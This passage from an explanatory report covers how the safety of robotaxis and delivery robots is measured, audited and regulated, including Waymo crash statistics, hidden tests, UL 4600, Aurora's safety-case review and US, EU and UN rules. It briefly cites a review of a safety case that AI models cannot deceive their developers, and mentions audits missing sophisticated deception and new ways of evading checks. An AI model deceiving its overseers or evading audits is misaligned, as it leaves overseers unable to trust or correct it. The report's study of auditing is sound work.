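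Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. The airbag evidence is stronger because it shows the same 82% reduction and shouldn't depend on who was in the car.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Koopman notes that human crash rates vary a good deal with circumstances. Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Some narrower comparisons are possible, though, such as with drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers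 and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

Correcting for unreported crashes matters more. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, its 82% figure would be about 74%. Each of these adjustments lowers the headline figure by several points, but none comes close to eliminating it. An assessor could reasonably accept that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on the streets they use now, but distrust the exact percentage.

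Safety is harder to prove in new places. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June, and its data page now shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove in Atlanta, so a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

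Waymo also leaves freeways out of its comparison, because it says it has too few miles on them, and none of its cities gets much snow. The 82% figure therefore gives no direct evidence about the freeway closures that led to the California ban.

Other companies can't use Waymo's record as evidence that their own vehicles are safe either. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS figures, limits its results to the vehicles studied. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but the other companies don't publish theirs, so the IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Koopman expects it to be years before anyone knows how safety turns out at scale.

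### Fifty successes in fifty trials

Robot developers usually have far fewer trials than Waymo has miles. If a robot arm succeeds in all 50 trials, RAND's formula shows only that its failure rate is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$ at 95% confidence. With one failure in the 50, that limit rises to 9.1%. The table shows how many trials a developer needs for stricter limits, and how long they take at five minutes per trial.

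| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Time | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5 hours | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 104 days | about 47,400 |

The times assume that the arm works 24 hours a day and someone resets the scene instantly. Several arms could share the work, as long as they are the same model and run the same software.

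At one failure in 10,000 tasks, a hundred robots that each do 100 tasks a day would have about one failure a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when they fail. For failures that injure someone, a hospital would probably want a far lower limit than any in the table.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the robot will do. If an arm lifts the same cup from the same spot 29,956 times, the developer has good evidence about that cup in that spot, but none about a wet cup or a hand reaching across the table. Trials in which an engineer straightened the cup first are not clean successes.

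### What an average can hide

A crash rate is an average over everything that the cars meet. If a share $w_k$ of the miles falls in situation $k$ and the crash rate there is $r_k$, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

Suppose a car has Waymo's average rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, except near construction closures, where its rate is 1,000 times as high. If one mile in 10,000 passes a closure, the car's overall rate would be 0.74. Human drivers have a rate of 3.77, so the car's rate would be 80% lower than theirs instead of 82% lower.

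Over 271.3 million miles, this fault would cause about 18 injury crashes at closures. Anyone who sorted the crash reports by situation would notice them, but only after people had been hurt. A fault that appears once in a hundred million miles might not have caused a crash yet, and a heavy tail may contain many such faults.

Waymo breaks its results down into 11 types of crash, and they vary widely. Its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark, but its rate of rear-end injury crashes was only 48% lower, and these made up nearly half of all its injury crashes. In most rear-end crashes, the Waymo is the car in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of hitting the car ahead was 91% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower.

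These types describe how vehicles collided, so they don't include sources of difficulty such as closures, floods and police directing traffic. Driving conditions can matter a lot. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human drivers in most matched situations but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk. That study included both self-driving cars and cars that only assist a driver, so the figure may not apply to robotaxis. Waymo's comparison can't be used to check it, because its human mileage is an annual average that doesn't distinguish times of day.

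Crash rates leave out some harms. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may delay it by several minutes without hitting anything. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that 25% of the incidents in the city of Austin's public log from July 2023 to June 2026 involved robotaxis that blocked traffic or ignored police directions. This is a share of reported incidents, so it does not show how often robotaxis do either. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman object to the industry treating collision rates as the only measure of safety that matters.

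In response to concerns about unexpected stops, Waymo says its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. But to match police data, which leave out vehicles that were not hit, it counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo car. If two drivers swerve around a stopped robotaxi and hit each other, Waymo's figures omit the crash. To judge such harms, a city would need its own log of blocked roads and delayed emergency vehicles, and a count of the emergency scenes that the cars passed without trouble.

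## What an independent auditor can examine and sign

Crash rates, coverage figures and estimates of the probability of unseen cases mostly come from the developer, who wants to sell the product. An independent auditor can check much of this evidence and sign an opinion on it. How far a city or a hospital can rely on that opinion depends on what the auditor checked and how.

Suppose a company has run 20 delivery robots on the pavements of a town centre for two years, with staff watching remotely. It now wants to run 200 and asks an auditor whether its tests cover the situations the robots will meet.

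### The claim and the access

The auditor first has the company put its claim in writing: at up to 6 km/h, by day or night, when there is no snow or ice, version 3.1 in up to 200 robots does not hit anyone or enter the road outside a crossing. If the claim is vague, the company can narrow it later to fit the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes a system for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models, recommends that auditors also write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results.

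The auditor then needs the category list, the recordings and their labels, the results of all tests (including abandoned ones), the incident log, interviews with staff, and a robot running the version that customers will get. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

For companies that will not reveal this much, *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) describes a procedure that needs less access. The developer runs most of the tests, largely in simulation, and gives the auditor only a grade for each (fail, acceptable, fair or good). The auditor physically repeats the tests that have no grade, those whose grades look inconsistent, and some others as spot checks.

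Spot checks catch widespread errors but easily miss rare ones. If 10 of 1,000 grades are wrong and the auditor repeats 30 tests at random, the chance of including any of the wrong ones is about 26%. An auditor with the test logs could probably check far more results for the same money, because reading a log is cheaper than staging the scene on a track.

### The category list

The developer knows its system best, so de Gelder and Op den Camp expect it to supply the list of tests. The auditor separately describes the range of tests that the ODD requires and looks for gaps in the developer's list. If an important test is missing, the process starts again, because the developer may not have designed the vehicle to pass it.

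For the delivery robot, the auditor could consult the town's complaints log, accident reports, other operators' incident records, and people who use wheelchairs or guide dogs. Audit team members should first work alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which concerns an argument that certain AI models cannot deceive their developers in dangerous ways, recommends separate first readings to avoid groupthink.

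Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of what both omit. Suppose the company lists 60 categories of situation, and the audit team, without seeing that list, writes down 40. Of these, 36 are on the company's list, so the company thought of 90% of what the auditor thought of. If it also thought of 90% of all relevant categories, the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{60 \times 40}{36} \approx 67.$$

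The two lists together contain 64 situations, which leaves about three that nobody has named. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The estimate of three is probably too low, because people tend to overlook the same odd situations.

### Coverage figures and supporting evidence

The company reports that it has at least 20 examples in 57 of its 60 categories, or 95% coverage. The auditor recomputes this from the recordings and labels. The four categories that the auditor added have no examples. In two of the 57, reviewers find that the labelling program labelled shadows as kerbs, and fewer than 20 real examples remain in each. Coverage falls to 55 of 64, or 86%.

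A safety case may contain hundreds of smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so auditors usually check a sample. If an auditor picks 59 of 400 claims at random and finds that the evidence supports them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 400 lack support, which could still be 19 claims. The sample also has an 85% chance of leaving out any particular claim, such as the one about the emergency stop. It therefore makes sense to check every claim on which a serious injury could depend and sample only the rest. The auditor should also choose the sample, because the company would naturally offer its best evidence.

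### Hidden tests

A company that knows the tests can prepare its robot for them. Good results on a familiar test can be misleading, as with the robot-arm models that did well on LIBERO but failed once someone moved the objects. Auditors can guard against this with hidden tests, which the developer doesn't see in advance.

A robot may also do worse on hidden tests because they are harder. To rule this out, the auditor can write 120 tests for the listed categories, give a random 60 to the company several months ahead, and keep the other 60 hidden. If a robot passes 59 of the known tests but only 50 of the hidden ones, the company has probably tuned it to the known tests, since so large a difference would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The robot in this example passes 59 and 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

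Hidden tests may stay hidden only once, because the robot's cameras record them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. The auditor can also disconnect a physical robot from the company's servers and erase its recordings after the test. But engineers need to see the failures to fix them. A workable compromise is for the auditor to hand over the failed tests after the audit and write new ones for the next version, which costs money each time.

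Hidden tests also don't extend the category list by themselves. If neither the company nor the auditor has thought of a situation, nobody will write a test for it.

### Faults in the tests

A robot may fail a test because the test itself is faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each task's instructions, files and scoring rules. It reported major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

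The study excluded embodied AI, so nobody knows the rate for robots, but the three kinds of fault have obvious equivalents in robotics. The robot examples below are invented.

| Where the fault lies | Example from software benchmarks | Equivalent for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task is to sort records, but the scorer accepts only an order that the instructions don't mention | The robot must "wait for the pedestrian", but the scorer has an unstated time limit |
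| Environment | The task requires a program that isn't installed | The simulated kerb is too high for the robot's wheels |
| Scoring | A correct program fails because its output lacks a final line break | A robot that stops for a child fails because the parcel is late |

The agent makes mistakes too. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently proposed corrections, which Wang and colleagues broke down into 21 faults. The agent found 14 of them and partly identified three more. Only 58% of its findings on those tasks clearly matched one of the 21 faults, although some of the others may have been real faults that the maintainers missed. Reviewers checked 11 findings on other tasks by hand and judged eight to be right. An auditor can use such an agent to find suspicious tests, but a person should check each one.

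Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and changed the ranking of the models.

For safety, a test fault that lets a bad system pass is worse than one that fails a good system. NAVSIM's early scoring had the worse fault because it ignored cars driving the wrong way. An auditor can check for both faults with two simple trials. A person steering the robot by remote control should be able to pass every test, and a robot with its pedestrian detection switched off should fail the tests that involve pedestrians.

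### The unseen probability

Good–Turing would give an estimate from the existing collection, but an auditor with new data can use a simpler calculation. The company based its list on the first year of the pilot, so the auditor freezes the 64 categories and picks 30,000 trips at random from the second year.

A program flags three trips that include a situation outside all 64 categories, and reviewers confirm them. Because the program may have filed other new situations under familiar headings, reviewers also watch 3,000 of the remaining trips in full and find none. The upper limits for flagged and overlooked situations, each at 97.5% confidence, add up to

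$$\frac{8.77}{30{,}000} + \frac{3.69}{3{,}000} \approx 0.03\% + 0.12\% = 0.15\%.$$

8.77 and 3.69 are the largest average counts compatible with finding three and none, respectively. Together, the two limits hold with at least 95% confidence, and the auditor might round the total up to 0.2%. Most of that total comes from the limited number of trips reviewed by hand, so reviewing more of them would lower the limit much more than giving the program more trips. If each trip takes 20 minutes, watching 3,000 at normal speed takes 1,000 hours.

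A fleet of 200 robots that each make 15 trips a day makes 3,000 trips, so a limit of 0.2% allows up to six trips a day with an unlisted situation. Many of these situations may be harmless, such as a street party that the robot waits out.

### Two opinions on a delivery robot

The auditor must record the result, including any exceptions. De Gelder and Op den Camp count it as a "non-conformity" when the vehicle barely passes a test or does worse in the auditor's tests than the developer reported. In their example, each non-conformity deducts one to three points from a starting score of 100, and a vehicle that loses all its points fails. An exception can also become a condition of approval. If a vehicle fails only in poor light, the auditor can advise the authority to allow it only between sunrise and sunset.

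The evidence in the example could support this opinion:

> We examined version 3.1 for use by up to 200 robots on the pavements and crossings of the town centre, at up to 6 km/h, by day or night, without snow or ice. The company's data contain at least 20 examples each of 55 of the 64 situations listed in Annex A. We give no opinion on the other nine. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.2% of trips include a situation that is not on the list. This assumes that future trips resemble those of the second pilot year, that situations on different trips are independent, and that our reviewers recognised unlisted situations. The robot failed three of our 60 hidden tests, which Annex B describes.

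It could not support this one:

> The tests cover all edge cases, and the robot is safe to deploy.

No list of all edge cases exists, so the auditor has nothing to compare the tests with. The audit also found four categories that the company had missed and three trips that fitted none of the 64, which is evidence against the claim. Changing "all edge cases" to "all known edge cases" would not help much unless the opinion also stated who knew of them and where they had looked.

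Whether the robots are "safe to deploy" depends on coverage, what happens when a robot fails, and how much risk the town will accept. With 200 robots instead of 20, the pavements will be more crowded, and two robots may block each other at a narrow crossing. The first opinion's assumption that future trips resemble the pilot could therefore be wrong from the first day, but readers can see the assumption and question it.

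### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products, first published in April 2020. It covers cars and other products that operate without human supervision, and its third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard sets rules for the developer's safety case but does not prescribe the technology. According to UL Standards & Engagement, it sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the developer defines "safe" in its own safety case and must justify that definition.

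Most of the standard's several hundred pages are prompts about things to consider. Examples in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Developers must address some prompts and may skip others that don't matter for their product. An auditor can use the prompts as one of the outside sources for checking a category list. But under the scope clause, as given in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add their own prompts.

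Under ANSI/UL 4600, developers assess themselves and also need an independent assessor. Koopman, who led the technical work on the standard, writes in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the developer's own experts make the technical judgement about the safety case, while the independent assessor mainly checks that it is complete and traceable. This means that no required part is missing and that a reader can follow each claim to its evidence. A safety case can be complete in this sense even if its list of situations omits fallen patients or flooded roads.

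The assessor also does not have to come from outside the company, although Koopman encourages outside assessment. This reference does not count an employee as an independent auditor. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* reports that the 2022 edition revised the rules on external and independent assessment, so a company that claims conformance should state which edition it used and who did the assessment. The assessment report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the safety case, and the company may keep the report private.

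The evidence that the standard requires can also hide rare cases. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used a draft of the standard, a developer must support its claim about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. These rates are averages, like crash rates, so an auditor should ask for them by category.

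### Edge Case's review of Aurora

Aurora develops a self-driving system for trucks and runs driverless freight services in the United States. In the first quarter of 2026, it hired the Pittsburgh firm Edge Case to review its safety case. Over three months, Edge Case examined the structure of the whole safety case but only a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. It had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff.

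The reviewers compared the safety case with UL 4600, ISO 26262 (a standard on hazards from faults in vehicle electronics), the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's safety case framework, and safety elements from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. They found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

The announcement gives no judgement on scenario coverage and mentions no claims about it, though the reviewers may have examined some. A safety case can be well structured, follow industry practice and be up to date even if the tests include very few kinds of road closure. The announcement also doesn't specify the number of claims, the sample size, the software version, the operational design domain, any exceptions, or whether Edge Case repeated Aurora's tests or ran its own.

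Edge Case also says it confirmed that Aurora's safety claims "are backed by hard facts", but it checked only a sample, so it could be sure of this only for the claims in that sample. TruckNews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* calls the sample "representative", a word that isn't in the announcement. If Edge Case deliberately chose the most dangerous claims, the sample wouldn't be representative, but the review would probably be more useful.

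Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case says he does not help choose projects and does not review or influence the reports. Nothing published contradicts this, and the companies disclosed the connection. But a board normally oversees the managers whose staff write the reports, so the conflict remains even if he stays out of each project.

The two companies are also connected through UL 4600. Koopman was chief technology officer at Edge Case Research, as the firm was then called, when he led the technical work on the standard. Aurora had a seat on the panel that approved it, as did Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and now Aurora's chief safety officer. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in a presentation for Edge Case Research, listed Aurora among the standard's industry supporters. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small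 field and don't show that the review was wrong, but they make it more valuable to have an auditor with no ties to either company check a few of the same claims.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels that tell readers how much an audit could have detected. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
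|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of the system, some documents and interviews | Gaps between the documents and actual practice, deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, safety case, incident records, staff from several departments | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
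| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million a year |

They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Edge Case's review of Aurora lasted long enough for level 2, and Edge Case apparently had the necessary access. But auditors at level 2 would verify most or all aspects of the safety case, and Edge Case checked only a sample of the claims.

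Stating a level would help readers of robot audits as much as readers of language-model audits. Several of the level 2 methods would also help, such as repeating a sample of the developer's tests and checking that the audited version is the one in use. The warnings about examining too little also apply to robots. A company may show the auditor its newest robot while hundreds of older ones are still at work. A perception program and a braking system may each pass their tests, yet the robot may stop too late because the program sends its results to the brakes too slowly. Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse when the system changes materially, which suits robots that receive regular software updates.

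Other parts transfer less well to robots. A language model can answer thousands of test questions in an hour, but a robot needs a place, people and someone to reset the scene, so even a level 1 audit may take longer and cost more. The higher levels rely heavily on records of computing power, which can reveal secret training runs, but for a delivery robot it matters more whether the company has reported every collision. Inspectors could look for unreported collisions by checking repair invoices, insurance claims and purchases of replacement bumpers.

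### Payment, expertise and secrecy

Auditors who depend on the developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would bar fees that depend on the result, but they admit that this isn't enough. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, limits on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client, and standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. In other fields, the income limit is typically 10% or 15%, which may be too strict when there are so few possible clients. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

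These rules reduce the problem but don't remove it while the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment matters most for judgements, such as whether a simulated pedestrian is realistic enough. It matters less for a coverage figure that a second auditor can recompute from the same files, so audits should rely on repeatable calculations where they can. Making an individual auditor personally responsible may also help. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

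Many of the people who understand these systems work for or own shares in the companies that build them, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, with their interests disclosed, while a lead auditor without shares in the company takes responsibility for the whole audit. This seems reasonable for robots, where much of the work also needs other skills. For example, a statistician can check the sampling, and a nurse may know more than a robotics engineer about what happens in a hospital corridor at night.

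Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, since recordings show passers-by and test results can reveal how the sensors work. Auditors can address most of these concerns by working on the company's premises or its monitored computers, under contracts with penalties for leaks. The public still has to trust the auditors because it can't see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reservations and reasoning, with a redacted version for outsiders. Aurora and Edge Case could publish how many claims the reviewers checked, how many concerned scenario coverage, and how many lacked support, without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

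## Who may require or grant approval

An auditor's opinion has no legal force of its own. A public authority can refuse a permit or order a recall, but only where a law gives it that power. These laws differ on who judges a system, whether that happens before or after release, and whether the developer must show which situations its tests cover.

Suppose a developer has tested its robotaxi on hundreds of freeway closures, but never on one where a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the cones. In some countries, an official would read about the tests before the cars could carry passengers, and might notice the gap. In others, nobody outside the company would have to see what had been tested until something went wrong.

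The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rules | Who judges | When | What they require on scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal standards | The manufacturer | Before sale; the regulator may check later | Nothing yet on how the system drives |
| US exemptions from those standards | The regulator (NHTSA) | Before sale | No fixed list; NHTSA sets conditions case by case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national authority or its technical service | Before sale | The manufacturer presents its choice of normal, critical and failure scenarios |
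| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | A national authority | Before sale | A safety case for the stated ODD, plus tests that the assessor chooses |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (not yet fully in force) | The transport secretary | Before self-driving use | Safe and legal driving in stated places and circumstances |
| Chinese vehicle permits | The industry ministry | Before sale | The first permits named roads and top speeds; a national standard follows in July 2027 |
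| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | The manufacturer, or an outside body for some learned safety functions | Before sale | A risk assessment, but no list of scenarios |

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, NHTSA writes the federal vehicle safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. NHTSA can then investigate and order recalls. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the standards are mostly written for vehicles with a human driver. They cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, and none yet includes a test of how an automated system drives. The developer in the example could therefore truthfully certify its cars without ever having tested the closure with the police officer.

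It would not need federal permission either if the cars kept their ordinary controls, as Waymo's Jaguars do. A manufacturer that leaves out the steering wheel or pedals may break standards that mention them, so it normally applies for an exemption. As a result, NHTSA examines a vehicle before release because it lacks pedals, while a car with pedals and much worse software needs only any permits the states require.

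Amazon-owned Zoox, which builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, received an exemption in July 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, or 5,000 in all. Waymo's June recall covered nearly 3,900 cars.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out the four grounds on which the law allows such exemptions. One is economic hardship. Makers of automated vehicles usually rely on the other three, which cover a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard, a low-emission vehicle that isn't unreasonably less safe, and a vehicle at least as safe overall as those that comply. None of the grounds refers to scenarios. But NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest, and it may attach any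 terms it considers appropriate, so it could ask for evidence of coverage.

In the past, NHTSA rarely attached conditions, and when it did, it fixed one set for the whole life of the vehicles. It now bases the first authorisation on what the system can do at the time, and can widen or change it later. This suits coverage claims, because a larger fleet needs more evidence.

Zoox needed state as well as federal permission to charge passengers. According to InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work*, it could charge them only in Las Vegas at first, because Nevada was the only state that had agreed. Zoox also published its testing framework, which covers hardware, software and operations, but InsideEVs did not know whether the company would publish the results.

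Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, itself instead of applying for an exemption. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that NHTSA is examining the process and technical data behind that certification, for up to 1,000 cars. The question is whether a car without these features can comply with standards that specify them. Compliance would not show how a Cybercab behaves at, for example, a flooded junction.

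NHTSA is meanwhile rewriting these standards. It has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal, as well as rules on wipers, defrosting and the gear display, for vehicles that no human will ever drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Transport Topics (2026) that the agency wants to keep the same performance requirements and remove the "design-restricting elements". NHTSA expects that manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions once the changes are complete. The changes make sense, since these vehicles have no human driver who needs a clear windscreen. But they would also remove NHTSA's main opportunity to look at a commercial robotaxi before release, unless a standard for driving is in place first.

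### A standard that developers can prepare for

NHTSA began work on such a standard on 10 March 2026. It is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for it, so the standard may not exist for several years.

A federal standard must be practicable and objective, and manufacturers must be able to make sure their vehicles will pass. This is fair to manufacturers, but it makes hidden tests difficult. If the standard specified a road closure with twelve cones and one police officer at published positions, every developer would train on exactly that closure.

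NHTSA could instead publish a wide range of closure layouts and draw each test from it at random, so a developer would know the range but not the particular layout. Manufacturers might object that they can't be sure of passing a test they haven't seen, and it's unclear whether a court would agree.

Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that on 26 June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles. Participants would have had to submit independent assessments of their safety cases and safety management.

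### Type approval in the European Union

In the European Union, an authority decides whether to approve a vehicle before it is sold. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as cars that park themselves. The manufacturer submits its documents to a national approval authority, which assesses them itself or uses a technical service, a testing organisation that it appoints.

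The regulation defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS means automated driving system. It divides scenarios into three groups. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable and uneventful, and failure scenarios involve broken components. Critical scenarios include sun glare that blinds a camera, human factors, miscommunication, and edge cases such as "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence".

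The manufacturer must describe its "selection of nominal, critical and failure scenarios". The developer in the example would have to explain which closures it chose, and an alert official could ask about the police officer. The regulation also sets parameters for the traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant ones. But the manufacturer makes the first selection, and the application can look complete if neither the developer nor the official thinks of the police officer.

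The safety standard also leaves a gap. A system poses an "unreasonable risk" if the overall level of risk is higher than with a human driver in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Read literally, this allows a car to handle closures badly if it does well enough elsewhere. An authority could compare closures separately and reject such a car, because the definition mentions "situations", but the manufacturer would have a good argument that only the "overall" risk counts.

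Annex II, as adopted in 2022, also suggested a target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. By the $3/p$ rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That is 750 million miles at 25 mph, or nearly four years at Waymo's current mileage, so before approval a manufacturer has to rely on scenarios, simulation and argument instead.

The European Union also limits the scale of deployment. Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* reproduces the Commission's explanation that manufacturers have been able to sell driverless vehicles since 2022 under a small-series scheme, which caps how many of each type can be registered. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment lifted this limit for automated valet parking in March 2026. The change doesn't cover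 robotaxis. Car parks are a sensible place to start because speeds are low and the surroundings vary much less than a city's.

Vehicle approval does not include permission to run a service. Member states keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate on their roads, so a robotaxi company may need a separate decision about its routes.

### The status and contents of the UN rules

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a United Nations forum had adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, in two texts with similar contents but different legal effects.

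UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. It isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to these countries on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. It won't apply in countries that object or give notice that they won't apply it from the date it takes effect.

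The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China. It doesn't bind anyone directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory should begin the process of putting some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it can't. The United States voted in favour, but its manufacturers will keep certifying their own vehicles unless American law changes.

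Both texts centre on the developer's safety argument. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft requires the manufacturer to describe the ODD, write a safety case showing that it has validated the system for that ODD, and monitor the vehicles in service. The rules rely more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the forum's own account, which is included in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

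This is probably the right choice for rare situations, since no fixed course can contain them all, but it relies heavily on the assessor. The assessor carries out confirmatory tests and may choose the scenarios based on the system's features, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed explanation of this rule says the tests "can be within, at the boundary of or outside the ODD". An assessor who thinks of the police officer can therefore stage that scene even if the developer has excluded it from the ODD.

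The rules do include some lists. An annex describes behaviours of other road users, with about as much detail on animals as on pedestrians and cyclists. In May, a group called Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts put off the decision.

Some of the gaps are more serious. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the United Kingdom points out in a September paper that the regulation contains requirements without matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. If a requirement has no assessment provision, two authorities may check it very differently or not at all. The drafters also left a common way of describing ODDs for later. Without one, two developers can describe the same streets differently, which makes their coverage hard to compare.

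These differences matter because of mutual recognition. If the authority in a country without trams approves a robotaxi, other countries may have to accept that approval, even though the officials who gave it had little reason to ask about trams. Manufacturers could also apply to the most lenient authority. A review of mutual recognition is planned for the next phase.

The United Kingdom has also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that the full assessment would not have to be repeated for every vehicle model. Some tests would still have to be done on each model, because a line of cones may look quite different from a camera mounted half a metre higher.

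The overall standard is the safety of a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, since one might compare its system with a model of a reference driver and another with a list of expected behaviours. Developers would have some freedom to define what counts as safe, as they do under UL 4600.

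Japan has begun discussing end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to steering. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's failure or find its cause. This also weakens scenario tests, because if a car stops for one police officer and nobody can tell why, it's hard to say whether it will stop for the next. The Netherlands has proposed dealing with AI through company processes that cover data, model development and changes, without AI tests for each product. Auditing a company's data collection process is useful, but an auditor should also examine the data itself and count the closures in it.

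In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but treats them as the beginning of a framework rather than final validation of the technology. That seems fair, because the drafters have left much open.

The United States may borrow from this work. According to Sidley, NHTSA's agenda includes identifying which "behavioral competencies" (things an automated system must be able to do) will require assessment. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with a proposed chapter on work zones. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

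### Britain and China

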